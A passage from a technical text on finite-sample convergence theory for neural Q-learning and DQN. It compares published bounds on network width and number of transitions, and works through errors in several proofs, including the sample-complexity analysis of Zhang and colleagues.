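Here x is a vector of length 1 that encodes the state and action, wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i, and bᵢ is a random sign that training leaves alone. The starting weights W₀ are random too, and each wᵢ starts with a length of about 1. The first-order expansion around W₀ is

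Q(W; x) ≈ Q(W₀; x) + ∇Q(W₀; x)·(W − W₀).

For ReLU units, the right-hand side is the same network with each unit's on or off state fixed as it was at the start. It is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of x.

If each weight vector in a network of a million units moves by 0.001 in a helpful direction, each active unit changes the output by one millionth. About half the units are active at any input, so the output changes by about 0.5, although no weight vector has moved by more than 0.1% of its length.

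The expansion is wrong only for units that have switched on or off. A unit can switch at x only if its starting value wᵢ·x was smaller in size than the distance it has moved. Cai and colleagues assume that the data don't cluster near any plane through the origin, so the fraction of inputs where this happens is at most proportional to that distance. Let B be the total distance ‖W − W₀‖. The distances of the m units add up to at most B√m, so at an average input at most about B√m units have switched. Each contributes an error of at most its own distance divided by √m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared error is at most B²/m times the number of switched units, which gives

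mean-square linearization error ≤ constant × B³/√m.

The root-mean-square error therefore falls as m^(−1/4). The bound at a single input falls only as m^(−1/6), because the movement could be concentrated on units that are close to switching there. Smooth activation functions give a better bound. Each unit's neglected term is then proportional to the squared distance it moves divided by √m, so the total is at most of order B²/√m at every input.

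### From a linear model to a rate of 1/√T

After each transition, neural Q-learning updates the weights by

W ← W − η × ( Q(W; x) − r − γ max Q(W; s′, ·) ) × ∇Q(W; x),

where η is the step size. If the new weights lie outside a ball of radius B around W₀, the algorithm projects them back to the nearest point of the ball, which keeps the linear approximation valid. There is no frozen copy here, so the targets change with every update, as they do in Baird's example of divergence. The proof therefore needs a condition on the data.

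Consider the linear model, and let W\* be the point in the ball where the average update no longer pushes the weights toward any other point of the ball. Let fₜ be the difference between the model's outputs at Wₜ and at W\*, and hₜ the difference between its largest values at the next state. With ‖·‖ for the root mean square over the data, the average update pulls Wₜ toward W\* with a strength of at least

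‖fₜ‖² − γ‖fₜ‖‖hₜ‖.

Assume that ‖hₜ‖ ≤ ‖fₜ‖/(γ + ν) for some ν > 0. Then the pull is at least κ‖fₜ‖², where κ = ν/(γ + ν). Let Dₜ be the expected squared distance from Wₜ to W\*, and let G² bound the expected squared length of the update before multiplication by η. Expanding the square gives

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ Dₜ − 2ηκ E‖fₜ‖² + η²G².

The projection can't increase the distance, because W\* lies in the ball. When we add these inequalities over T steps, all the distances cancel except the first and last. Since D₀ ≤ B²,

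average of E‖fₜ‖² over the run ≤ B²/(2ηκT) + ηG²/(2κ).

With η = B/(G√T), the two terms are equal, and the bound is BG/(κ√T). The mean-square error falls as 1/√T, so halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as many steps.

This bounds the average error over the run. In a linear model, averaging the weights averages the outputs, and the squared error of the averaged output is at most the average of the squared errors. The network with averaged weights therefore satisfies the same bound, up to the linearization error.

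Linearization also disturbs each update, which adds a term of order B times the root-mean-square linearization error to the bound on the mean-square error. For the ReLU network this term is B^(5/2)/m^(1/4), which shrinks very slowly as the width m grows.

### The two founding theorems

For neural Q-learning, Cai and colleagues prove that the network with averaged weights has a mean-square distance from the linear solution at W\* of order

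B²/√T + B³/√m + B^(5/2)/m^(1/4).

The transitions are drawn independently from the long-run distribution of a fixed exploration policy. The expectation averages over the starting weights as well as these draws. The linear solution equals Q\* if the linear model can represent Q\* with weights in the ball. Otherwise an approximation error remains.

In the running example, Q\* may reach 10. The network's outputs start close to zero, and moving the weights by B changes the output at any input by at most about B/√2, so B must be at least 14. A root-mean-square error of 0.5 means a mean-square error of 0.25. With all hidden constants set to 1, the last term of the bound falls to 0.25 at a width of about 7 × 10¹³ units. Cai and colleagues give the constants of the first term only for evaluating a fixed policy, where the term is at least 16B²/((1 − γ)²√T). This expression takes about 1.6 × 10¹² steps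 to fall to 0.25, with one transition per step.

Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, extend the analysis to ReLU networks with any number of layers and to transitions from a single trajectory. The policy is fixed, and the trajectory must mix at an exponential rate. The projection keeps every layer within a distance of order 1/√m from its starting weights, which in their scaling still allows the output to change by a constant amount. With high probability over the starting weights, the average over the run of the expected squared error is at most

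3 × (approximation error)/(1 − γ)² + Õ(1/√T) + C × √(log(T/δ) × log m) / (β × m^(1/6)),

where the approximation error is the mean-square distance from Q\* to the linear class and β plays the role of κ. The last line of the proof states the bound for the final network, but the theorem it relies on covers only the average.

Two other details of the theorem need correcting before anyone uses it. It states a step size proportional to 1/T, while its proof uses 1/√T. The proof's step size is the right one, because a step size proportional to 1/T would make the term B²/(2ηκT) in the derivation above constant in T. The stated width condition grows only linearly with the input dimension d, but a lemma in the proof also requires the radius to exceed a multiple of d^(3/2)/m^(3/4). For the chosen radius, this means a width of at least order d⁶.

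The factor 3/(1 − γ)² is also doubtful. To get it, Xu and Gu assume that applying the Bellman operator and then projecting onto the linear class shrinks the error at every state and action by a factor of γ. But the Bellman operator contracts the largest error, while the projection is only guaranteed not to increase mean-square distances, so their combination need not contract in either norm. The condition on exploration can repair this step, but then κ replaces 1 − γ, and the approximation error has to be measured at the worst action in each state.

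Their linearization lemma, however, holds simultaneously at all inputs of length 1. The convergence argument restricts these theorems to average errors, because it controls only ‖fₜ‖.

### What the condition on exploration demands

When the goal is to evaluate a fixed policy, the next state and action have the same long-run distribution as the current ones. Then ‖hₜ‖ = ‖fₜ‖, and the pull is at least (1 − γ)‖fₜ‖² without further assumptions. Q-learning instead takes a maximum at the next state, and the exploration policy may rarely choose the maximizing action.

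Suppose the class contains a function that ranks one action first in every state, and a second function that differs only in being slightly higher for that action. If the exploration policy chooses this action with probability p, then ‖f‖² = p‖h‖², so the condition requires p ≥ (γ + ν)². At γ = 0.9, p must exceed 0.81. Four actions can't all have a probability above 0.81, so the condition fails in the running example for any class that can adjust the actions separately. With four equally likely actions, the condition would require a discount below 0.5.

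Xu and Gu state the condition in terms of matrices of gradients, and their version has the same difficulty. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong but know of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning. A larger ball and a wider network make the function class richer, which reduces the approximation error but makes the condition harder to meet.

### The objection about log T

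Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization*, argue that Xu and Gu's result gives no sample complexity. They summarize the bound as Õ(1/√T) + Õ(√log T), where the second term comes from linearization and increases with T. On this reading, the bound doesn't guarantee a small error for any number of steps.

The summary leaves out the factor 1/m^(1/6). In the original theorem, the width m may depend on the planned number of steps T, and the user has to fix both before training anyway because the step size depends on them. With m = T³, the linearization term is of order log T/√T and goes to zero. The theorem therefore gives a sample complexity if β doesn't shrink as the network grows and the approximation error is small enough. For a mean-square error of ε, it requires about 1/ε² transitions and a width of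 about 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors.

The objection is correct for a network of fixed width, where the bound eventually grows with T, though slowly. At δ = 0.01, going from a million to a trillion steps increases the linearization term by about a third. The required width is the more serious problem. With T at a million and the constants and β set to 1, the term falls to 0.25 at a width of about 5 × 10¹¹. At that width, each matrix between two hidden layers would have 2.5 × 10²³ weights.

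### Solving the regression as a convex problem

Gaur and colleagues avoid linearization by changing the training method. They use fitted Q-iteration with a network that has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and rewrite each round's regression as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global.

For a batch of n inputs, each unit is active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. For a fixed pattern of activity, the unit's output on the batch is linear in its weights. The convex problem includes a separate linear model for every possible pattern, with constraints that keep each model consistent with its pattern. If the original network has enough units, both problems have the same minimum, and the convex problem's solution can be converted back into network weights.

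The difficulty is that there can be on the order of r(n/r)ʳ patterns, where n is the number of transitions and r is the rank of the data. With nine inputs (eight sensor readings and a number for the action) and a million transitions, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁶ patterns. The algorithm therefore samples patterns at random, ignores the constraints while it runs projected gradient descent, and restores them afterward. The number of gradient steps per round grows as 1/ε², and each step uses the whole batch, whose size also grows as 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as much computation per round, even if the number of sampled patterns stays the same.

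Their theorem bounds the average value lost by the final policy by

ε + (2φγ/(1 − γ)²) × (√ε_bias + ε_D),

where φ is a concentrability coefficient, ε_bias is the mean-square approximation error of the network class and ε_D is the error from sampling only some of the patterns. The total number of transitions is Õ(1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)), all of them independent draws from a simulator.

Neither more data nor more rounds reduces the second term. At γ = 0.9 its factor is 180φ, so √ε_bias + ε_D must be below 0.0028/φ to keep this term under 0.5. Gaur and colleagues expect ε_D to be negligible in practice, based on experiments with sampled patterns, but the theorem assumes a bound on it rather than proving one. They also assume that for every bounded function, some network comes within ε_bias of it, which is impossible for a network class of fixed size when ε_bias is small. The proof needs this only for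 the regression targets TQₖ.

The 1/ε² rate also depends on unspecified constants. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which bounds the excess squared loss but would normally give only the n^(−1/4) rate of Long and colleagues for the distance. The proof reaches 1/ε² only if the constants that convert loss into distance do not grow as ε shrinks.

### Fewer samples and narrower networks

*An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Ke, Wen and Zhang, 2024) reduces the number of transitions needed from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε, where ε is the mean-square error, for both TD learning and Q-learning on a single trajectory. Reaching a root-mean-square error of e therefore takes about 1/e² transitions, the same dependence on accuracy as when the values are stored in a table. The algorithm returns the last network instead of an average.

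The usual way to get this rate for a linear model is to assume that ‖fₜ‖² ≥ λDₜ for some λ > 0, so that a small error in the outputs implies a small error in the weights. The inequality for Dₜ then becomes

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 2ηκλ)Dₜ + η²G²,

and step sizes of order 1/(κλt) make Dₜ fall as G²/(κ²λ²t). In a wide network, many changes of weights leave the outputs almost unchanged, so λ may be zero. Ke and colleagues handle this by restricting the analysis to a subspace of the weights. They also use smooth activations, whose smaller linearization error reduces the required width from 1/ε⁶ in Xu and Gu's theorem to 1/ε².

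Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*, reduce the required width in another way when evaluating a fixed policy. They limit how far each unit's weight vector may move, instead of the total distance, so the movement can't concentrate on the few units that are close to switching at some input. They also analyze a version without projection that relies on early stopping.

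Published rates are easy to misread because Cayci and colleagues use ε for a root-mean-square error, while Ke and colleagues use it for a mean-square error. The table states every rate in terms of a root-mean-square error e and omits constants and logarithms.

| Analysis | Width | Transitions | Factors for halving e (width, transitions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues | 1/e⁸ | 1/e⁴ | 256, 16 |
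| Xu and Gu | 1/e¹² | 1/e⁴ | 4,096, 16 |
| Ke and colleagues | 1/e⁴ | 1/e² | 16, 4 |
| Cayci and colleagues, no projection | 1/e⁶ | 1/e⁶ | 64, 64 |
| Cayci and colleagues, limit on each unit | 1/e² | 1/e⁴ | 4, 16 |

### Where the dimension hides

The dimension of the state affects only the constants in these rates, whereas it appears in the exponent of the rates for smooth functions. Its effect can be seen in the infinite-width limit, where the linear approximation is exact and training depends on a fixed function K(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel. This kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′, so it measures how much an update at x′ changes the output at x.

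*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) derives a formula for deep Q-learning in this limit, with changing minibatches, frozen targets and a deterministic environment. While the batch and targets stay fixed, training for time t multiplies the errors on the batch by the matrix exp(−tK), where K contains the kernel values between the inputs. The error along each eigenvector of K therefore shrinks at a rate given by its eigenvalue. For two similar states with K = 1 on the diagonal and 0.999 off it, the eigenvalues are 1.999 and 0.001, so training corrects the average of the two errors about 2,000 times as fast as their difference.

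St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the formula by using it in place of the network on a grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. The training loss rose whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. This shows that the infinite-width model can follow changing targets, but they didn't compare it with a finite network or measure its distance from Q\*. In a second experiment, they used a solver to find state-action pairs for which the formula predicted extreme values, and added these pairs to the replay buffer. After 1,000 learning steps, this raised the average score of a softmax variant of DQN from 0.74 to 1.02, and that of DQN itself from 0 to 0.10. These results suggest that the predictions help exploration, but they don't show whether finite networks train as the formula predicts.

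The eigenvalues must become small when the state has many dimensions. In the network of Cai and colleagues, K(x, x) is the share of active units, about 1/2, so the eigenvalues over the data distribution sum to about 1/2 and the Nth largest is at most 1/(2N). If the cube is cut into 10⁸ cells, as for a table, then among the functions that can take a different value in each cell, at least one has a learning speed of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹. Even with exact gradients, gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs on the order of 200 million steps to fit that function.

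In the bounds of Cai and colleagues, this difficulty enters through the radius B. To fit a component of root-mean-square size c with eigenvalue λ, the weights must move by c/√λ. For c = 0.5 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁹, B is about 7,000. If the hidden constants are 1, reaching a mean-square error of 0.25 then takes 4 × 10¹⁶ steps and a width of about 8 × 10⁴⁰. If Q\* is smooth enough to have almost no such fine detail, B can be much smaller. For kernel models, Steier replaces the number of state-action pairs with an effective dimension, which roughly counts the eigenvalues above a chosen level.

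Some earlier analyses of TD learning require the smallest eigenvalue to be positive over all states. Cayci and colleagues point out that the network's width must then be much larger than the number of states, which removes its advantage over a table. They instead assume a bound on the size of the weights that represent the value function. The resulting class of functions can approximate any continuous function on a compact set, but the bound may have to grow as the approximation improves.

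*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (November 2026) has the dimension in the exponent of the width. For an agent that sees only part of the state and remembers its last few actions and observations, the mean-square error in a fixed policy's values is at most of order

m^(−1/6) + m^(−4/p) + 1/√K + (1 − ρ)^ℓ,

where p is the number of network inputs, K the number of update steps, ℓ the length of the memory and ρ a measure of how quickly old observations stop mattering. An error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² steps and a width of ε^(−6) or ε^(−p/4), whichever is larger. If each remembered step supplies eight sensor readings and four numbers for the action, a memory of four steps gives p = 48. The width is then of order ε^(−12), and halving ε multiplies it by 4,096.

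This simplified bound assumes that suitable weights exist within a constant distance of the random start, however wide the network is. The term m^(−4/p) comes from an approximation theorem that constructs weights but doesn't show that they are close to the start. An m × m weight matrix chosen without regard to the starting one is typically at a distance of at least order m from it. The full theorem allows a distance of only about √m, so we need a separate proof that good weights exist within that distance.

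## Counting samples when a network of known size fits exactly

The theorems for very wide networks bound average errors and rely on weights that barely move. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a network of ordinary size gives Q\* exactly at some setting W\* of its weights, so learning Q\* amounts to finding W\*. When the weights are close to W\*, the outputs are close to Q\* at every state and action, even those missing from the data, so their theorem can bound the sup-norm error. The bound falls as 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay buffer. However, the proof has gaps, and some of them change which quantities the bound should depend on.

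### The algorithm and its assumptions

The network has L hidden layers with K ReLU units each, and its output is the average of the K units in the last layer. The input is a vector x(s, a) of d numbers, scaled to a length of at most 1. The algorithm is DQN with a target update after every M gradient steps. Let W⁽ᵗ⁾ be the weights at the start of round t. They supply both the targets and the greedy actions for the whole round, and the agent explores with probability εₜ. Each gradient step also adds a multiple β of the previous change of weights, a device called momentum. Unlike Fan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues include the gradient steps in the analysis. The theorem needs four assumptions:

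- Some W\* makes the Bellman residual zero.
- The minibatches are independent draws from the long-run distribution of the current ε-greedy policy. A real buffer also holds transitions from earlier policies.
- The starting weights lie within a distance of order ρ‖W\*‖/K of W\*.
- The number ρ, which describes the curvature of the loss near W\*, is positive.

ρ measures how much the outputs change when the weights move a short distance h away from W\* in the direction that affects the outputs least. The mean-square change, over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, is about h²ρ/K². The proof defines ρ this way, but the definition in the main text already contains the factor 1/K².

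ρ can't be large. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient with respect to one unit's weights is x/K if the unit is active and zero otherwise, so the squared length of the whole gradient is at most 1/K. There are Kd weights, and the least sensitive direction gets at most an average share, which is 1/(K²d). So ρ is at most 1/d, or 1/8 with the eight sensor readings as inputs.

It can also be zero, for example when one of the inputs marks an action that is never optimal, because the optimal policy's data then contain no information about the weights on that input.

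With two or more hidden layers, the main text's definition makes ρ zero for every ReLU network. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so there is always a direction in weight space along which the outputs don't change. The proof gets a positive value by measuring curvature one layer at a time, but this leaves out the interactions between layers, which create the flat direction. On this point the argument is sound only for one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues note that W\* need not be unique and measure the distance to the nearest valid W\*. That could be a first step toward a repair, but the curvature measure would also have to ignore the flat directions.

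### How the weights approach W\*

The proof, in the supplement *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Network*, compares the algorithm with gradient descent on

f(W) = the mean of ( Q(W; s, a) − Q(W\*; s, a) )²

over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. The agent can't compute f, because it doesn't know Q\*, but f has a simple shape near W\*. Its curvature at W\* lies between about ρ/K² and 6/K in every direction. Moving the weights changes the curvature by at most the order of ‖W − W\*‖/K, so it stays positive up to a distance of order ρ/K. Within that distance f is convex, and its gradient leads back to W\*. This is where the condition on the starting weights comes from.

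To bound the change in curvature, the proof must bound how often a unit is on under W but off under W\*. It does this by treating the inputs of each layer as if their distribution were the same in every direction. This fails beyond the first hidden layer, where the inputs are outputs of ReLU units and so are never negative.

The algorithm's gradient differs from the gradient of f for three reasons. Let eₜ = ‖W⁽ᵗ⁾ − W\*‖, R be the largest possible size of a reward, and Cₜ be the share of the greedy policy's choices that are not optimal.

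- The buffer is a finite sample. This adds an error of order (1/K) × √(d log q/N) × ‖W − W\*‖, where q sets the permitted chance of failure.
- The targets come from W⁽ᵗ⁾ and not from W\*. This adds at most about γeₜ/K.
- The data come from the ε-greedy policy and not from the optimal one. Zhang and colleagues bound this by |A|(Cₜ + (1 − Cₜ)εₜ)R/(1 − γ), where |A| enters through the possible mismatch between the two distributions.

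They combine these into a recursion for the weight error. Without constants, and with a factor slightly below 1 left out of the first term, it is

eₜ₊₁ ≤ γeₜ + ( C + (1 − C)εₜ ) × |A|R / ( (1 − γ)√N ),

where C is an upper limit on Cₜ over all rounds. As exploration fades out, the repeated errors add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times the second term, so the weight error settles at about C|A|R/((1 − γ)²√N).

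This contraction replaces the Bellman completeness condition used in the analysis of Fan and colleagues. The class does not have to contain TQ for every network Q, because each round only has to bring the weights closer to W\*.

The last step goes from weights to outputs. With one hidden layer, changing a unit's weights by wₖ − wₖ\* changes that unit by at most ‖wₖ − wₖ\*‖ at any input of length 1. Averaging over the units gives

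|Q(W; s, a) − Q(W\*; s, a)| ≤ ‖W − W\*‖/√K

for every state and action. So a bound on one distance between weights controls the largest error over infinitely many states. It also means that the exponential lower bound that Long and colleagues state for sup-norm errors does not apply, since only finitely many weights are unknown and training starts near the right ones.

In deeper networks, the sizes of the other layers' weight matrices multiply this bound. The proof treats those sizes as constants, but they must be large in the running example. With 1 added to every reward, as this network requires, Q\* reaches 20. With K = 64 and inputs of length at most 1, the product of the layers' sizes must be at least 20 × √64 = 160.

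### What the theorem states

Let T be the number of target updates. The theorem covers the last network, and holds with probability at least 1 − T/qᵈ. If

T ≥ log N / log(1/γ) and N ≥ c₁ × K³LdT × log q / ρ²,

and the exploration probabilities follow a schedule given below, then

‖Q(W⁽ᵀ⁾) − Q\*‖∞ ≤ c₂ × C|A|R / ( (1 − γ)²√N ),

where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants. The first condition makes γᵀ at most 1/N, so that little remains of the starting error.

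The factors in the condition on N have these sources:

| Factor | Where it enters |
| --- | --- |
| d, log q | The sampling error must be small in every direction of a layer's weights at once, with a small chance of failure in each. |
| K, 1/ρ | A gradient error of order 1/K must be small next to a curvature of ρ/K². Their ratio is K/ρ, which gets squared. |
| L | The gradient errors of the L layers add up. |
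| T | Each round needs new data, and the proof adds up the rounds. |

For plain gradient descent, this reasoning gives K²L²d log q/ρ² transitions per round, or K³L² log q/ρ² if K is larger than d, because the deeper layers have K inputs each. The theorem's K³Ld is of similar size when K is 64 and d is 8. But the proof ends with LdT log q/ρ, which has no K and only one power of ρ, so the printed condition doesn't follow from the printed derivation.

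Zhang and colleagues call the result almost optimal in d and L, because the number of weights grows linearly in each. The result is far from optimal in K. A network with K = 64, L = 2 and d = 8 has 64 × 8 + 64 × 64 = 4,608 weights, while K³Ld is about 4.2 million.

### From the error bound to a number of transitions

For a target error δ, we set the bound equal to δ and square:

N = C²|A|²R² / ( (1 − γ)⁴δ² ),

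without constants. In the running example with C = 1, the bound is 4/(0.01 × √N) = 400/√N. It reaches 0.5 at N = 6.4 × 10⁵, and removing the starting error then takes 127 target updates. Adding 1 to every reward doubles R and raises N to 2.6 × 10⁶.

The corollary on sample complexity prints something else:

(1 − γ)⁴ × C|A|²R² × K³LdT / δ².

The discount factor is on the wrong side of the fraction. As printed, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 10,000. C should also be squared, because squaring the theorem's bound squares C. At C = 0.1, this makes the saving a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

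The corollary also multiplies the error term by the condition on the buffer. With (1 − γ)⁴ moved to the denominator and ρ = 1, the running example would need

6.4 × 10⁵ × 64³ × 2 × 8 = 2.7 × 10¹²

transitions, before the factor T. Read literally, with (1 − γ)⁴ in the numerator, the formula gives 27,000.

The theorem sets two separate requirements on N, so N has to meet the larger one. For a 1% chance of failure, log q is about 3. With c₁ = ρ = 1, the buffer condition then requires about 2.5 × 10⁹ transitions, far more than the 6.4 × 10⁵ from the error term. With that many transitions, the error bound would be 0.008, so the accuracy target doesn't affect the required N. With ρ at its maximum of 1/8, the buffer condition grows by a factor of 64 or slightly more. The product in the corollary would be correct only if the constant c₂ grew like √(K³LdT), which the theorem doesn't state.

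The meaning of N is also unclear. In the proof's derivation of the buffer condition, N is the sum over all rounds, but in the algorithm it is the size of one buffer. If each of 127 rounds fills a new buffer with 6.4 × 10⁵ transitions, the total is 8.1 × 10⁷.

The figure of 6.4 × 10⁵ looks suspiciously low in any case. A table with 4,000 entries needed 1.6 × 10⁸ transitions at the sharp rate, and the network has 4,608 unknown weights. The error term has no factor for the number of unknowns.

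### Where 1/√N comes from

The 1/√N in this bound comes from the step size rather than from averaging N noisy observations, as in most statistical bounds. The mismatch between the ε-greedy and the optimal policy adds an error to the gradient that doesn't shrink with more data. Setting the step size η to 1/N in the proof keeps the effect of this error small.

A one-dimensional example shows that this can't work. Suppose the curvature is 1 and every gradient has a constant error of 1. The updates stop where the true gradient and the error cancel, a distance of 1 from the right answer, whatever the step size and momentum. But at η = 0.01, the inequality in the proof gives a final distance of at most 0.1. The mistake is in the analysis of momentum, where the proof bounds the effect of an update by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that isn't symmetric. The eigenvalue gives the long-run speed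 of convergence, but the effect of a single update can be much larger.

The choice of η also causes problems with the number of rounds and gradient steps. The proof sets η = 1/T and takes T proportional to N, although the theorem allows T to be as small as log N/log(1/γ). The proof also sets the number of gradient steps per round to M = log(1/γ), which is about 0.1 at γ = 0.9. At the proof's convergence rate, with η = 1/N, K = 64, ρ = 1 and N = 6.4 × 10⁵, reducing the distance to the regression's solution tenfold takes about 118,000 gradient steps per round, or 15 million over 127 rounds.

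The mismatch is less of a problem than the proof's bound implies. Some network fits Q\* exactly, so it fits on any distribution of data. The error from the mismatch contains the factor Q(W) − Q(W\*), which goes to zero as the weights approach W\*. The proof replaces this factor with its largest possible value, of order R/(1 − γ), which leaves an error floor in the bound that depends on C and |A|.

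Meanwhile, the proof omits a floor that does exist. It treats r + γ max Q(W\*; s′, ·) as equal to Q\*(s, a) for every transition, but this holds only on average over the random next state s′. Let σ be the standard deviation of this target. With one hidden layer, the average noise in the gradient has a typical length of at most σ/√(KN). If all of it falls in the least sensitive direction, dividing by the curvature ρ/K² gives a weight error of σK^(3/2)/(ρ√N), and so an output error of at most

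σK / (ρ√N)

at every state and action. This again falls as 1/√N, now because of averaging. In the running example σ can be as large as 9. With K = 64, ρ = 1/8 and N = 6.4 × 10⁵, the bound for a single round is 5.8, more than ten times the target. If later rounds add up the errors as usual, each round may contribute at most 0.05, and that takes about 8.5 × 10⁹ transitions.

Since σ is of order R/(1 − γ) and the rounds contribute another factor of 1/(1 − γ), squaring gives K²R²/(ρ²(1 − γ)⁴δ²). The horizon and the target error have the same powers as in the theorem, but the size of the network replaces C and |A|.

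All of this assumes that the weight error shrinks by a factor of γ in each round, which the proof doesn't establish either. Errors in the targets can shift the gradient by up to γeₜ/K. If the curvature is ρ/K², this can move the regression's solution by γ(K/ρ)eₜ. For γ = 0.9, K = 64 and ρ = 1, that is about 58eₜ instead of the assumed 0.9eₜ.

A better argument may exist close to W\*. If the greedy actions there are optimal and the data follow the optimal policy, the next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one. The root-mean-square error over the data then shrinks by a factor of γ in each round, as it does when evaluating a fixed policy, at least while the network is nearly linear in its weights. Converting between weight distance and root-mean-square error introduces a factor of about √(7K/ρ), or 21 for these values, but only once rather than in every round. The initial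 weights would have to be closer to W\* by a similar factor.

### Starting close to W\*

If the hidden constant is 1, the theorem requires the distance between the starting weights and W\* to be at most ρ/K times the length of W\*. For K = 64 and ρ = 1, this is 1.6% of that length. Random weights of the same length as W\* are typically about 141% of that length away. Relabeling the hidden units gives other copies of W\*, but a random start is practically never within 1.6% of any of them.

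A start this close may leave little to learn. If the starting weights of a network with two hidden layers are all 1.6% too large, its outputs are about 3% too large. For values up to 20, that is an error of up to about 0.6, slightly above the target of 0.5. With ρ at 1/8, the permitted distance is 0.2%, and a start with all weights too large by that amount already meets the target.

A reviewer objected that the condition demands too much of the initial policy. Zhang and colleagues reply that the condition concerns the optimization, not the policy. They write that C₀ measures the quality of the initial policy and can take any value below 1 if the buffer is large enough. They add that the loss of a deep network has countless local minima, and that a condition of this kind is the state of the art.

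The last point is fair, since proofs that gradient descent recovers the weights of a particular network commonly need a good start. But a good start also limits how wrong the initial policy can be. Weights near W\* give outputs near Q\* everywhere, so the initial policy can choose wrongly only where two actions have nearly the same value. C₀ can be close to 1 only if nearly all states have such actions. An agent that begins with no knowledge of the task doesn't meet the starting condition, and the theorem doesn't explain how it could come to meet it.

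### An exploration schedule that uses the unknown error

The theorem doesn't allow an arbitrary sequence of exploration probabilities. It prescribes

εₜ = cₑ√N × eₜ / ( (1 − C)|A|R ) − C/(1 − C),

with a constant cₑ between 0 and (1 − γ)². Exploration should therefore decline in step with the weight error. Substituting this into the recursion shows why: the second term becomes cₑeₜ/(1 − γ), so it shrinks along with eₜ, and the weight error falls by a factor of

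γ + cₑ/(1 − γ)

in each round. The theorem prints γ + cₑ(1 − γ) instead. The difference matters at the upper end of the permitted range. With γ = 0.9 and cₑ = 0.01, the printed factor is 0.901, but the one that follows from the recursion is exactly 1, which means no progress at all.

With cₑ = 0.005, the factor is 0.95. If C = 0.5 and N = 6.4 × 10⁵, the schedule is εₜ = 2eₜ − 1. Since εₜ is a probability, it is capped at 1, which doesn't harm the recursion. The agent therefore acts at random until the weight error falls to 1. It then explores less and less, and stops exploring when the weight error reaches 0.5, about 14 rounds later. At this slower setting, the final error C|A|R/(cₑ√N) is twice the value in the theorem, so reaching the same target takes four times as much data.

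Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more exploration enlarges the region from which training converges, but the effect is tiny. In their condition on the weights at the start of a round, exploration appears only in a factor of the form 1 − (1 − εₜ)/√N. With 6.4 × 10⁵ transitions and constants set to 1, going from no exploration to fully random actions increases the permitted distance by about 0.1%.

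The agent can't compute this schedule, because it contains eₜ, the distance to weights that the agent doesn't know. In response to reviewers, Zhang and colleagues replace eₜ with its upper bound, the starting error multiplied by the contraction factor once per round, and keep εₜ from falling below cₑC/(1 − C). Replacing eₜ is valid if the contraction factor is correct, because the recursion then shows that a bound that holds in one round also holds in the next. With these changes, εₜ declines geometrically toward a small constant, much like the schedules people already use. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Pong, it fell geometrically from 1 to 0.01.

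The new schedule still requires e₀, C and the constants hidden in √N. Overestimating e₀ does limited harm, because the agent just explores for longer. C is harder to determine. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it from C₀, using data from the initial greedy policy, but counting that policy's wrong choices requires knowing the optimal actions. The theorem supports exploring less as the estimates improve, but it doesn't provide a schedule that someone could compute before training.

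### Can the error be exactly zero?

As the weights approach W\*, the greedy policy should make fewer mistakes. Another corollary therefore assumes that Cₜ is at most of order eₜᵅ for some α between 0 and 1. Putting this into the error bound gives e ≤ |A|R × eᵅ/((1 − γ)²√N), and solving for e gives

e ≤ ( |A|R / ((1 − γ)²√N) )^( 1/(1 − α) ).

For α = 1/2 in the running example, the bound is 160,000/N, which falls faster than 1/√N. For α = 1, the inequality is e ≤ (400/√N) × e. Once N exceeds 160,000, only e = 0 satisfies it, which matches the sup-norm error of zero in the corollary.

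A reviewer objected that the assumption refers to the path the algorithm takes. Zhang and colleagues answer that it follows from a condition on the weights alone, namely that the greedy policy differs from the optimal one by at most a constant times ‖W − W\*‖. This is reasonable if few states have nearly tied actions. Under the earlier condition on the gap between actions, an output error of ε causes wrong choices in at most a fraction B(2ε)ᵅ of the states, which is the assumed form.

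The conclusion is still false when next states are random, as an example with three states and one action per state shows. State 0 leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and both lead back to state 0. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. With only one action, every choice is optimal and Cₜ is always zero, so the corollary's assumption holds for every α. The values of states 1 and 2 differ by 1, so at γ = 0.9 the target at state 0 is 0.45 above or below its mean. After 10,000 visits to state 0, the average target has a standard deviation of 0.0045. Even if the frozen network equals Q\*, the next regression will typically miss Q\* at state 0 by about that much.

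No other algorithm can avoid this, because finding the value of state 0 requires estimating the probability of reaching state 1, and an estimate from n random draws has an error of order 1/√n. The faster rates for α between 0 and 1 fail for the same reason. The main theorem also fails when C is close to zero, because its bound is proportional to C and the omitted noise is not.

The claim is plausible in a deterministic environment, because the targets then contain no noise, W\* fits all of them at once, and enough varied data can determine the weights exactly. Even so, a finite number of gradient steps would only bring the error close to zero.

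### Dependent transitions

An appendix replaces the independent minibatches with data from a trajectory. It assumes that the distribution of the state after k steps is within λνᵏ of the long-run distribution, for some ν below 1. The factor |A| in the error bound then grows to

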